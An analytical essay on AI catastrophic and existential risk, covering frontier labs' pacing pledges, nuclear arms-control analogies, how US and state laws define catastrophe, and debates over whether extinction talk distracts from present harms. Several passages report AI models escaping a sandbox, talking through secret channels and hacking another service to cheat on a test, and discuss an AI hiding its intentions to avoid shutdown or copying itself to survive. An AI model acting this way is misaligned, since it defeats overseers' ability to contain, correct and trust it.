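Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the waiting period almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. If AI systems improving their successors needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, six 14-day waiting periods would total 84 days. That is too short for most research programmes, though Amodei himself calls the waiting period a first small step. The six-week delay may be better evidence of real concern, because the company gives something up now and rivals can use the time.

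OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Based on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, publishing the figures may also lead companies to cut corners on safety if they learn they are close to their rivals.

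The same people are still building more capable systems. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders gave as one reason that the technology would lead to a much better world than people can imagine today. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei argues that if Anthropic did not build AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would get it instead.

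Fear of disaster is not enough to make a company stop developing AI, and it can give the company a respectable reason to continue. Suppose five companies are developing AI, and each believes that the total risk of disaster is 10% and that it is more careful than the others. Each expects that if it left, a less careful rival would take its place and the risk would rise to 11%. All five then have a reason to stay, even if none of them cares about profit or power, though at least some must be wrong about being more careful than the rest. If all five stopped together, the risk from their work would fall to almost nothing.

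### What is different about AI?

The history of nuclear weapons is a doubtful guide to AI, partly because private companies build AI. The governments that feared nuclear war also controlled the weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis because each could order missiles to be moved. With AI, much of the recognition of the danger is in companies that cannot bind one another. The American government could bind the companies under its jurisdiction, but it doesn't accept the danger. One advantage of private ownership is that if governments did become frightened, they could stop a company without an army much more easily than a nuclear state.

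AI could also bring far larger benefits than nuclear weapons do. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cancer and cardiovascular disease kill about 30 million people a year, so if AI would cure both, a year's delay would mean about 30 million preventable deaths. But reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8.2 billion), which is a small reduction for someone who puts the risk at 10%. The benefits explain why people want to keep building AI, but a careful person might still choose to wait.

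AI has not yet had an event comparable to Hiroshima. The closest so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, communicated through secret channels and hacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to cheat on a test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name appeared, adds that agents had begun breaking loose in May and that the full extent became clear only in August. The incidents showed that AI systems can evade their developers' limits, but not that such systems could defeat humanity, so people who already doubted this could go on doubting it.

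The lack of a demonstration of AI's danger may matter less than it seems. Governments saw what the bomb did to two cities and still built tens of thousands more. Nobody had demonstrated nuclear winter, yet Gorbachev said that computer models of it were a stimulus to act. A full demonstration of an existential danger would also come too late for anyone to learn from it.

Gunitsky sees a deeper difference in deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works because every state's cities, people and industry are within reach of the enemy's missiles. A misaligned AI, Gunitsky argues, has no territory, population, successors or voters to protect. People could threaten to switch it off, but the threat would deter it only if it expected them to follow through and valued its own continuity. A system that can copy itself to another server may lose little by being shut down.

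The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that an advanced AI would value staying in operation. This is of limited help, because a system with a reason to fear being switched off has the same reason to hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off. Some systems may not fear being switched off at all. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe agents taking self-sacrificial action in the summer's incidents.

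Gunitsky finds a closer parallel in how civilian rulers deal with their armies. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but such an army could also seize power. Autocrats who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty instead of competence, divide the command and restrict the flow of information between units, which makes the army worse at fighting. Sandboxes and other safety measures likewise limit what an AI can do. The comparison explains why safety measures put companies and governments at a disadvantage while they are competing, just as a ruler with a dangerous neighbour can't weaken the army much without risking defeat.

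Gunitsky's argument is persuasive about deterring an AI, but the argument from shared recognition is mostly about deterring the people who might build one, and they do have cities, families and other things to lose. Any restraint therefore has to work earlier than it did with nuclear weapons. States could build the bomb and then deter one another from using it, but if a superintelligence escaped control, there might be nobody left who could be deterred.

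The best reason to think AI agreements are possible is that countries signed nuclear treaties despite rivalry and the hope of benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either had stationed any there, but they gave up little, since missiles on the ground served them well enough. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up what some of them expect to be the most valuable technology ever made. The Baruch plan of 1946 would have required governments to give up the bomb, and it failed. The successful treaties also took time. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and several AI researchers think they have less than ten.

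Even rivals who want an agreement can fail to agree on how to check it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were divided over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would require. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow three. They settled for a partial ban, which needed no inspectors.

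## How does policy debate confuse the two?

Before inspectors can check a rule, the people who wrote it have to agree on what it forbids. In laws, company policies and public argument, "catastrophic" and "existential" cover harms that range from a few dozen injuries to the end of humanity. Five mistakes are common:

- treating catastrophic and existential risks as a single category;
- using "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes;
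- calling a danger existential because it threatens one country, or simply because it is very important;
- comparing how likely one danger is with how bad another would be;
- assuming that a danger is not urgent because it is not existential, or is unlikely because experts disagree about it.

### One legal term for both kinds of risk

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It requires the government to report on such risks every ten years, and the RAND study by Willis and colleagues was the first assessment. The Act's definitions, now in the U.S. Code (2022), begin by clearly distinguishing the two kinds of risk. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale. Many philosophers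 would also count permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse as existential risks.

The Act then introduces a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". It covers threats that could cause significant harm to civilisation or "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". American law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States. Read literally, the definition would therefore include a solar storm that blacked out the American power grid for months, even if nobody elsewhere lost electricity. Putting "existential" in the name is a mistake, because a threat can meet the definition without threatening humanity's existence.

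The four senators who introduced the bill defined such a threat more narrowly. Their text, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), required it to be capable of seriously harming or destroying civilisation "at the global scale", or of causing human extinction. The final version dropped the global scale and extinction and added infrastructure. Congress evidently still had very large disasters in mind, since the Act's examples include nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues also kept catastrophe and extinction separate in their assessment. But under the final definition, a politician who quotes only the combined term could correctly call a long power cut an existential threat.

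People also merge the categories when they describe laws. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes SB 1047, a Californian AI bill from 2024, as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. The governor vetoed that bill but signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 mentions loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, but its duties also cover disasters far smaller than extinction. Someone who heard only that such laws were about existential risk might oppose them for the wrong reason, thinking them useless because extinction is impossible.

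### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties and takes effect a year later. Companies also have their own policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first in 2023, 11 others have followed, and these policies are a foundation for both states' laws. The table compares the two laws with the federal Act and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

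| Text | Term | Smallest harm that counts | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk | Human extinction | Since December 2022 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to civilisation worldwide | Since December 2022 |
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Current company policy |
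| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same as in California | From January 2027 |

Some researchers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. That is about 16 million times California's threshold, which includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

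Size is only part of the state definition. As the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
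- escapes the control of its developer or user.

An AI system that stole more than $1 billion on its own would cause a catastrophe under the law's definition, even if it hurt no one. But the law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so the AI-driven nuclear war that Slovic and Lin fear would probably not count if American leaders started it lawfully.

Legislators also changed the threshold while the bills were in progress. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's original bill also used 100, but called the result "critical harm". In March 2026, New York brought its definitions closer to California's by halving the number and adopting the graver-sounding word "catastrophic".

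A low threshold makes sense for laws whose main purpose is to collect information. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. If developers had to report only after a tenth of humanity had died, the reports would come too late. The thresholds are also minimums, so the laws cover an AI that kills billions as well as one that kills 51. The mistake is to apply a probability estimated for one threshold to another.

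How much this matters depends on how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Suppose the chance that an incident kills more than *x* people is proportional to

*x*<sup>−*a*</sup>

If *a* is 0.5, which is close to the pattern for wars, an incident that kills 820 million people is about 4,000 times less likely than one that kills 50. A 10% chance of the smaller disaster would then imply a chance of about 1 in 40,000 of the larger one, or about 1 in 160 million if *a* is 1. AI may not follow this pattern, since a system that escaped human control might be stopped early or not at all. But a reader who sees a 10% estimate of "catastrophic risk" needs to know the threshold before comparing it with the chance of a nuclear war.

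OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, adds another term, "systemic risk", whose definition includes risks of severe harm. The company's safeguards also cover many harms below its threshold of thousands of casualties, so the gap between its policy and California's law need not leave anything unprotected. But the gap does mean that a company could truthfully report a low risk of severe harm while its risk of a "catastrophe" as the law defines it was considerably higher.

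### "Existential" as emphasis

In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk" that could kill or harm "many, many people", according to a Business Insider headline cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Harm on that scale is not necessarily existential, since a severe earthquake can also kill or harm many people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes a less clear case. One speaker argues that relying on AI could erode the knowledge civilisation depends on, and that losing it irreversibly would be an "existential danger". This could qualify under Ord's definition, because a permanent loss of that kind might destroy most of humanity's potential, but it would not qualify under the US Act unless everyone died.

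The word has been used similarly in climate policy. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, notes that a US president and several federal agencies have called climate change an existential threat, but that the RAND assessment did not. He concludes that climate change is not an existential risk. The passage he quotes is more cautious, saying that any single way climate change creates risk might not amount to a global catastrophe. Several together could still be worse. His conclusion also depends partly on the Act's wording. If warming permanently cut the number of people the Earth could support, Greaves would count that as a possible existential catastrophe, but it would not meet the Act's definition, which requires extinction.

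Governments also call a threat existential when they mean that one country might cease to exist. Russia's nuclear policy of 2020 allowed it to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. The destruction of a state can be a terrible loss without endangering humanity, as Bostrom recognised when he put genocide in the "local" row of his table. Confusing the two is particularly dangerous with nuclear weapons, because a government that uses them to save itself may start a war that endangers everyone else.

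### Comparing one danger's odds with another's stakes

Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war "an imminent threat" and asked whether extinction from AI was "equally pressing". This compares the likelihood and timing of a nuclear war with the severity of an AI disaster. A fair comparison would use the same outcome for both.

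Whether nuclear weapons or AI appears more dangerous can depend on which outcomes are compared. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was about ten times as likely as extinction from AI, but they also thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

The statement invited this confusion by placing "the risk of extinction from AI" beside "nuclear war" without specifying whether it meant any nuclear war or one that killed everyone. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects instead to likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, arguing that its disruption of society more closely resembles the uncertain, spreading effects of nuclear winter. The article warns that the simpler comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The comparison with nuclear winter is useful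 for understanding how an AI disaster might unfold, but it doesn't imply a milder disaster, since most of the deaths in the worst nuclear wars would come from the famine that nuclear winter caused.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* also argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. That is a reasonable test of the signatories' sincerity, but their conduct is weak evidence about the danger. Someone who fears systems ten years away can consistently want to start work on the danger now without shutting down data centres today.

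### "Not existential" and "contested"

One reader of Pielke's essay asked whether Congress could now take "a less urgent and more long range perspective" on climate legislation. Pielke had not suggested this, and had written that the risks of climate change were significant and would need continued policy. The reader seems to have inferred that climate change was not urgent because it was not existential. Covid-19 never threatened to end humanity, but in early 2020 governments had weeks to act.

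Urgency depends on the time left before a disaster and the time people need to prevent it, so an existential danger can be less urgent than a catastrophic one. A distant danger can also be more urgent than a close one. If a danger is ten years away and the precautions take twelve years, people are already two years late, whereas they have eighteen months to spare if the danger is two years away and the precautions take six months.

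A related error is to treat a contested danger as an unlikely one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after sixty years without AI that recursively improves itself or strategically works against its makers, people should consider near-term catastrophe from superintelligence unlikely and give priority to present harms. The absence of warning signs is strong evidence of safety only if a real danger would probably have produced them by now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will escape human control. If a real danger had a 90% chance of showing signs by 2025, their absence lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the chance was only 10%, because the machines were still too weak, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

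For most of those sixty years, computers were too weak. *Humanity in the Age of AI* also acknowledged that its data, which ended in 2025, could not rule out later acceleration. By the paper's reasoning, the sandbox escape by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 should push the estimate back up.

Disagreement among experts is also a poor reason to pick a low number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". If half of the experts put the chance of disaster at 10% and half at 0.1%, someone who can't tell which half is right should settle on about 5%, which is half the higher estimate but 50 times the lower one.

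### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings often argued that they drew attention away from more immediate problems. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that experts had warned for years of risks that were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee distinguished these fears from catastrophic risks, which it considered less likely than near-term risks such as cyberattacks but did not rule out.

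The best-known version of the charge is Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

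Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accused the journal of overlooking a basic rule of safety. According to Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule follows from expected loss. If a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than

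C ÷ L

A precaution that does as much harm as the loss of 1,000 lives is worth taking against a disaster that would kill 10,000 people if the chance of the disaster is above 10%. If the disaster would kill all 8.2 billion people, the chance need only be above about 1 in 8 million.

Price argues that this puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse mistake. He says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be as certain as its dismissal required when some of the field's leading scientists disagreed.

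Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. His own principle implies a much lower limit. If an air crash kills 100 people, matching the expected deaths per flight would require a chance of extinction of only about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. This is close to the yearly limit Kent derived from the rules on radioactive waste, and it is open to the same objection, that almost nobody could prove an activity is that safe. Price accepts that the principle could forbid nearly everything if people applied it to tiny probabilities. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, so his case depends on taking their estimates at least somewhat seriously.

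Price's rule shows that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but it doesn't settle how to divide attention between that danger and present harms. He thinks a community that works on both would waste less effort than two rival ones, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue for discussing both. He doesn't answer the editorial's complaint that warnings encourage competition between countries, which could be correct even if every warning were true. The model of a race between two states gives that complaint some support, because a larger prize can outweigh a greater fear.

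### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. All participants were American except in the second experiment, where half were British. They took real news stories about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Each participant saw five items on one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or benefits), except for a control group that saw none.

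The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of AI's immediate harms, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the numbers should be negative.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause the harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause the harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
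| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, only the rise of 0.18 in the first study was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study, the one result that resembles distraction, narrowly missed the usual limit of 0.05 with a *p*-value of 0.051. It did not recur when they measured impact again in the third study, with more participants. The same headlines did make people more worried about existential risks, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

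In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. One would expect the end of humanity to score far higher than biased decisions or job losses. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad. Schubert and colleagues found that most people do not treat extinction as uniquely bad unless something makes them think about the future.

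The researchers' own first study may have confused severity with probability, because it asked people to rate how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. The researchers later realised this and asked about likelihood and impact separately from the second study onwards.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction makes readers worry less about bias. However, they measured opinions after people read a few headlines, and critics such as *Nature* are at least as concerned about who gets funding and who takes part in decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

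Evidence on institutions is mixed. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by AI committees in US states. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, although 48% of a sample of academic papers on human-computer interaction and related subjects did. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the state reports, so fear of extinction had not crowded out other subjects there. That fear has had more influence at higher levels. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists a British prime minister's international summit in 2023 and more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received the next year for work on existential risk from AI. But to show that this was a distraction, critics would need evidence that the money or the ministers' time would otherwise have gone to present harms. The donors might instead have given to something unrelated to AI.

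### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

Some people who fear superintelligence think it wiser to campaign on job losses, terrorists using chatbots to make biological weapons, or the water that data centres consume. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this strategy. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons:

- The approach is dishonest, and people notice when someone argues from a concern that is not their real one.
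- It is probably unnecessary, because elected officials respond better to frank conversation than campaigners expect.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

The third reason is the most convincing. If campaigners justified a ban on superintelligence by the jobs it would destroy, a government could offer retraining and unemployment pay and consider the problem solved. The second reason rests on Soares' own meetings. He recalls a dinner where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and a sitting official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI wiping everyone out within three years. Politicians who agree to dinner with people worried about AI are not a random sample. Soares also admits that the politicians who agree with him lack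 the power to act alone.

The argument about honesty applies only to people who think that job losses are a side issue and pretend otherwise. Someone who worries about both can choose which to mention first without deceiving anyone. A listener can also support precautions without accepting the whole case. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's centre for AI, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares' book while remaining sceptical that the present course of AI will lead to human extinction.

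Some evidence from people inside government supports using milder language. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who dealt with AI or biotechnology in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies and civil society. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and seems "too far out". They suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, since officials already had procedures for mitigating risks. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within a few years they could tell a four-star general about such work without looking like "a doomsday prepper".

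One interviewee quietly convinced a senior aide to a member of Congress that some of these risks deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, the government was to spend a significant amount on related ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress did not really understand or care about the subject.

Nathan and Hyams think the right language depends on the obstacle. If officials neglect a risk by accident, because it is nobody's job, technical terms can get it onto the agenda. Plain talk of catastrophe may help when the obstacle is military competition or the pressure of elections, because leaders then need public support. A halt to superintelligence faces the second kind of obstacle, since companies and governments would have to give up something they badly want. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in using such language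 for the halt they propose, but not for every AI policy. A reporting rule such as SB 53 can pass without its supporters agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

### How policymakers see these risks

The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT and partly during the first months of Covid-19. Nathan and Hyams found the 16 participants through trusted contacts and those people's contacts, so their views cannot be taken to represent policymakers in general. But the interviews provide a description of the job from the inside, which surveys of the public cannot.

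Most interviewees already believed that existing safeguards were inadequate. A United Nations official responsible for health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". One interviewee who wrote AI policy was unsure what the international response to a sudden AI emergency would be. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 an epidemiologist who advised governments compared pandemic planning to American security before the attacks of September 2001, and feared that people would not see why they should have prepared until something happened.

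Their explanations had little to do with how catastrophe is defined or how likely it is. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next task. International civil servants said they had to answer to member states, respond to the daily news and compete with other agencies for the same budget. Others said a government's first duty in a crisis is to its own citizens, whatever agreements it has signed. Some also distrusted grand designs and preferred to extend arrangements that already worked. That may be sensible for familiar dangers, but it helps less with unprecedented ones.

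Vague words can still cost a health ministry funding. The United Nations health official said that when a ministry asks a treasury to pay for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know exactly what that means and what return it will get, but the term has no standard definition.

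## What should policymakers do differently?

Whether a government should pay for preparedness depends on whether people could recover from the disaster. If they could, food reserves, shelters and plans to keep the government running would save lives, so they are worth funding alongside prevention. These preparations achieve little against a disaster that would kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently without control of their future. For those disasters, governments have to rely on prevention, or on detecting the danger early enough to stop it.

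### Preventing a disaster and surviving one

In their 2024 study for the US government, Willis and colleagues listed remedies for six dangers. The table summarizes their entries for nuclear war and AI.

| Aim | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make the disaster less likely | Reduce international tensions; have fewer and less powerful weapons | Develop safe and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist |
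| Interrupt it or limit the damage | Strike the enemy's weapons; use air and missile defences; build shelters, evacuate people and disperse targets | Keep people in charge of high-risk decisions; monitor systems in use; keep the ability to modify or withdraw them |
| Respond and recover | Stockpile food and medical supplies; arrange for government to continue | "Not applicable" |

Willis and colleagues based the last entry on uncertainty about how an AI disaster would happen and what its results would be, so it doesn't mean that nobody could recover from one. A government can't stock the right supplies without knowing what kind of emergency to expect.

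Policymakers can, however, plan a response to some AI disasters. If hackers used AI to shut down a power grid, hospitals would need the same generators as in any other blackout. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* also lists a 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer on technical options for countering a rogue AI. "Not applicable" is therefore too broad for AI in general, though it may be right for the worst cases.

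Halving the deaths from a disaster reduces its expected loss as much as halving its probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people, an expected loss of 250 million lives. Halving the chance of war would save 125 million lives in expectation, and so would emergency food that halved the deaths. A 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 410 million lives, but food stockpiles would not reduce it.

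Early detection helps only if people can act on it. If *p* is the chance that a dangerous AI system appears, *d* the chance that people notice in time and *s* the chance that they then manage to stop it, the chance of disaster is

*p* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster unless it is stopped (*p*), an 80% chance of detecting the danger (*d*), and a 50% chance of stopping the system once the danger is detected (*s*). The chance of disaster is then 6%. Perfect detection would lower it only to 5%, while a perfect ability to stop the system would lower it to 2%. Better tests are of limited use to a government that cannot make a company switch its system off.

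Some measures that limit the damage from a disaster can also make one more likely. Destroying enemy missiles on the ground would save lives once a war had begun, but an enemy that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them early. Shelters could have a similar but weaker effect. In the earlier example of a race between two states, leaders who expected to survive and rebuild would race at a risk of up to 15%, compared with 5.5% for leaders who did not. Food reserves seem safer, since few leaders would be more willing to start a nuclear war because of them.

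Preparing to recover from a nuclear war also reduces existential risk. If supplies halved the chance that survivors would fail to rebuild, they would halve the existential risk from that failure, even if war remained just as likely.

### Ranking dangers by avoidable ill health

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a ranking that treats extinction separately from other harms. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that the commission's 37 experts compared threats across 204 countries and territories from 2025 to 2100. They measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

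The Commission put two of its 17 threats in a separate category because of their "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, for instance to make biological weapons. It ranked the other 15 by the amount of ill health that policy could still prevent, calculated as the gap between the best and worst plausible futures. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity came first with 23.1 billion DALYs, equal to about 46 Covid-19 pandemics. Low educational attainment and income inequality came next.

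The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* presents the Commission's work as a framework for prioritising action. But a finance minister could not easily use it to choose between obesity and nuclear war, because the two are not measured on the same scale.

Policymakers can roughly estimate the losses from these catastrophes in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). If extinction took an average of 40 healthy years from each of the 8.2 billion people alive, the loss would be 328 billion DALYs. At the same average, a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would mean a loss of 200 billion. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the Commission's odds for AI to the 2022 forecasting tournament, which also produced odds for a nuclear catastrophe.

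| Danger | Whose forecast | Chance by 2100 | Expected loss (DALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.4% | 1.3 billion |
| Extinction from AI | Experts | 3% | 9.8 billion |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 4% | 8 billion |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Experts | 8% | 16 billion |

On these figures, obesity is a bigger problem than either danger if we count only people alive today. Extinction from AI would be a bigger problem than obesity if its probability were above about 7%, which is lower than Evan Hubinger's estimate. If we also count 100 billion future people with 60 healthy years each, extinction would cause a loss of about 6,300 billion DALYs. Even at the superforecasters' probability of 0.4%, the expected loss would then be 25 billion DALYs, slightly more than from obesity. The ranking depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with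 survivors, which we can't determine from health statistics.

The comparison is also somewhat biased against AI and nuclear war, because the obesity figure is the gap between two extremes, more than any realistic programme would achieve.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the Commission's report. Benton wrote that AI and nuclear war top its pyramid of threats. Stoppel (2026), in *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit*, told German readers that the Commission considered quite different threats even more consequential. Benton's version fits a ranking by the severity of the worst outcome, while Stoppel's fits a ranking by how much ill health policy could prevent.

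A more serious problem is that the AI category is for malicious use, so it does not fit an AI that escapes human control without anyone intending harm. The tournament's odds, however, were for extinction from AI by any route. A government that used the list as a checklist might guard against terrorists and overlook the danger that led researchers to speak out in September. The Commission also left out "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. But its odds for AI are also expert opinion, so its choice of what to count is a little arbitrary.

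### Putting the nearer danger first

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave security officials different advice two years earlier. In its report *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers classify crises by how well governments could cope. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, and governments at first fail to manage it. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

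Drexel and Withers argue that officials should concentrate on catastrophic risks from AI because they are less speculative than existential ones and the AI capabilities that would create them are closer to being developed. They think these risks get too little attention because public debate is divided between bias and discrimination and human extinction. Many of these risks are new versions of dangers that the US government already treats as priorities, such as biological attacks, financial meltdowns and nuclear escalation.

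This advice is practical because agencies with budgets and trained staff already work on those dangers. The definition is also useful because it makes severity depend partly on preparation. An epidemic that would overwhelm every government today might be only a catastrophe in ten years if governments built vaccine factories in the meantime.

But a nearer danger should not always come first, because a more distant one may take longer to prevent. Some of the paper's judgements also look out of date. It found in 2024 that AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any field, and that an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China. The models that broke out of their sandbox and hacked another company in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which is American. If researchers such as Paul Christiano are right that people could lose control of AI very soon, the existential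 danger may now be about as close as the catastrophic ones.

Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) helps explain why people disagree about the order. It describes three views of AI:

- as a "mirage" that companies have oversold;
- as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity;
- as a path to an "autonomous power" that may escape human control.

The CNAS ranking makes the most sense for someone who sees AI as a normal technology. Someone who expects AI to become an autonomous power would reverse the ranking, and someone who thinks AI is a mirage would worry more about fraud and wasted investment. The Federation advises policymakers to state which view a proposal assumes and what evidence would change their minds.

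### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Neither ranking includes what prevention would cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do include it, and they argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

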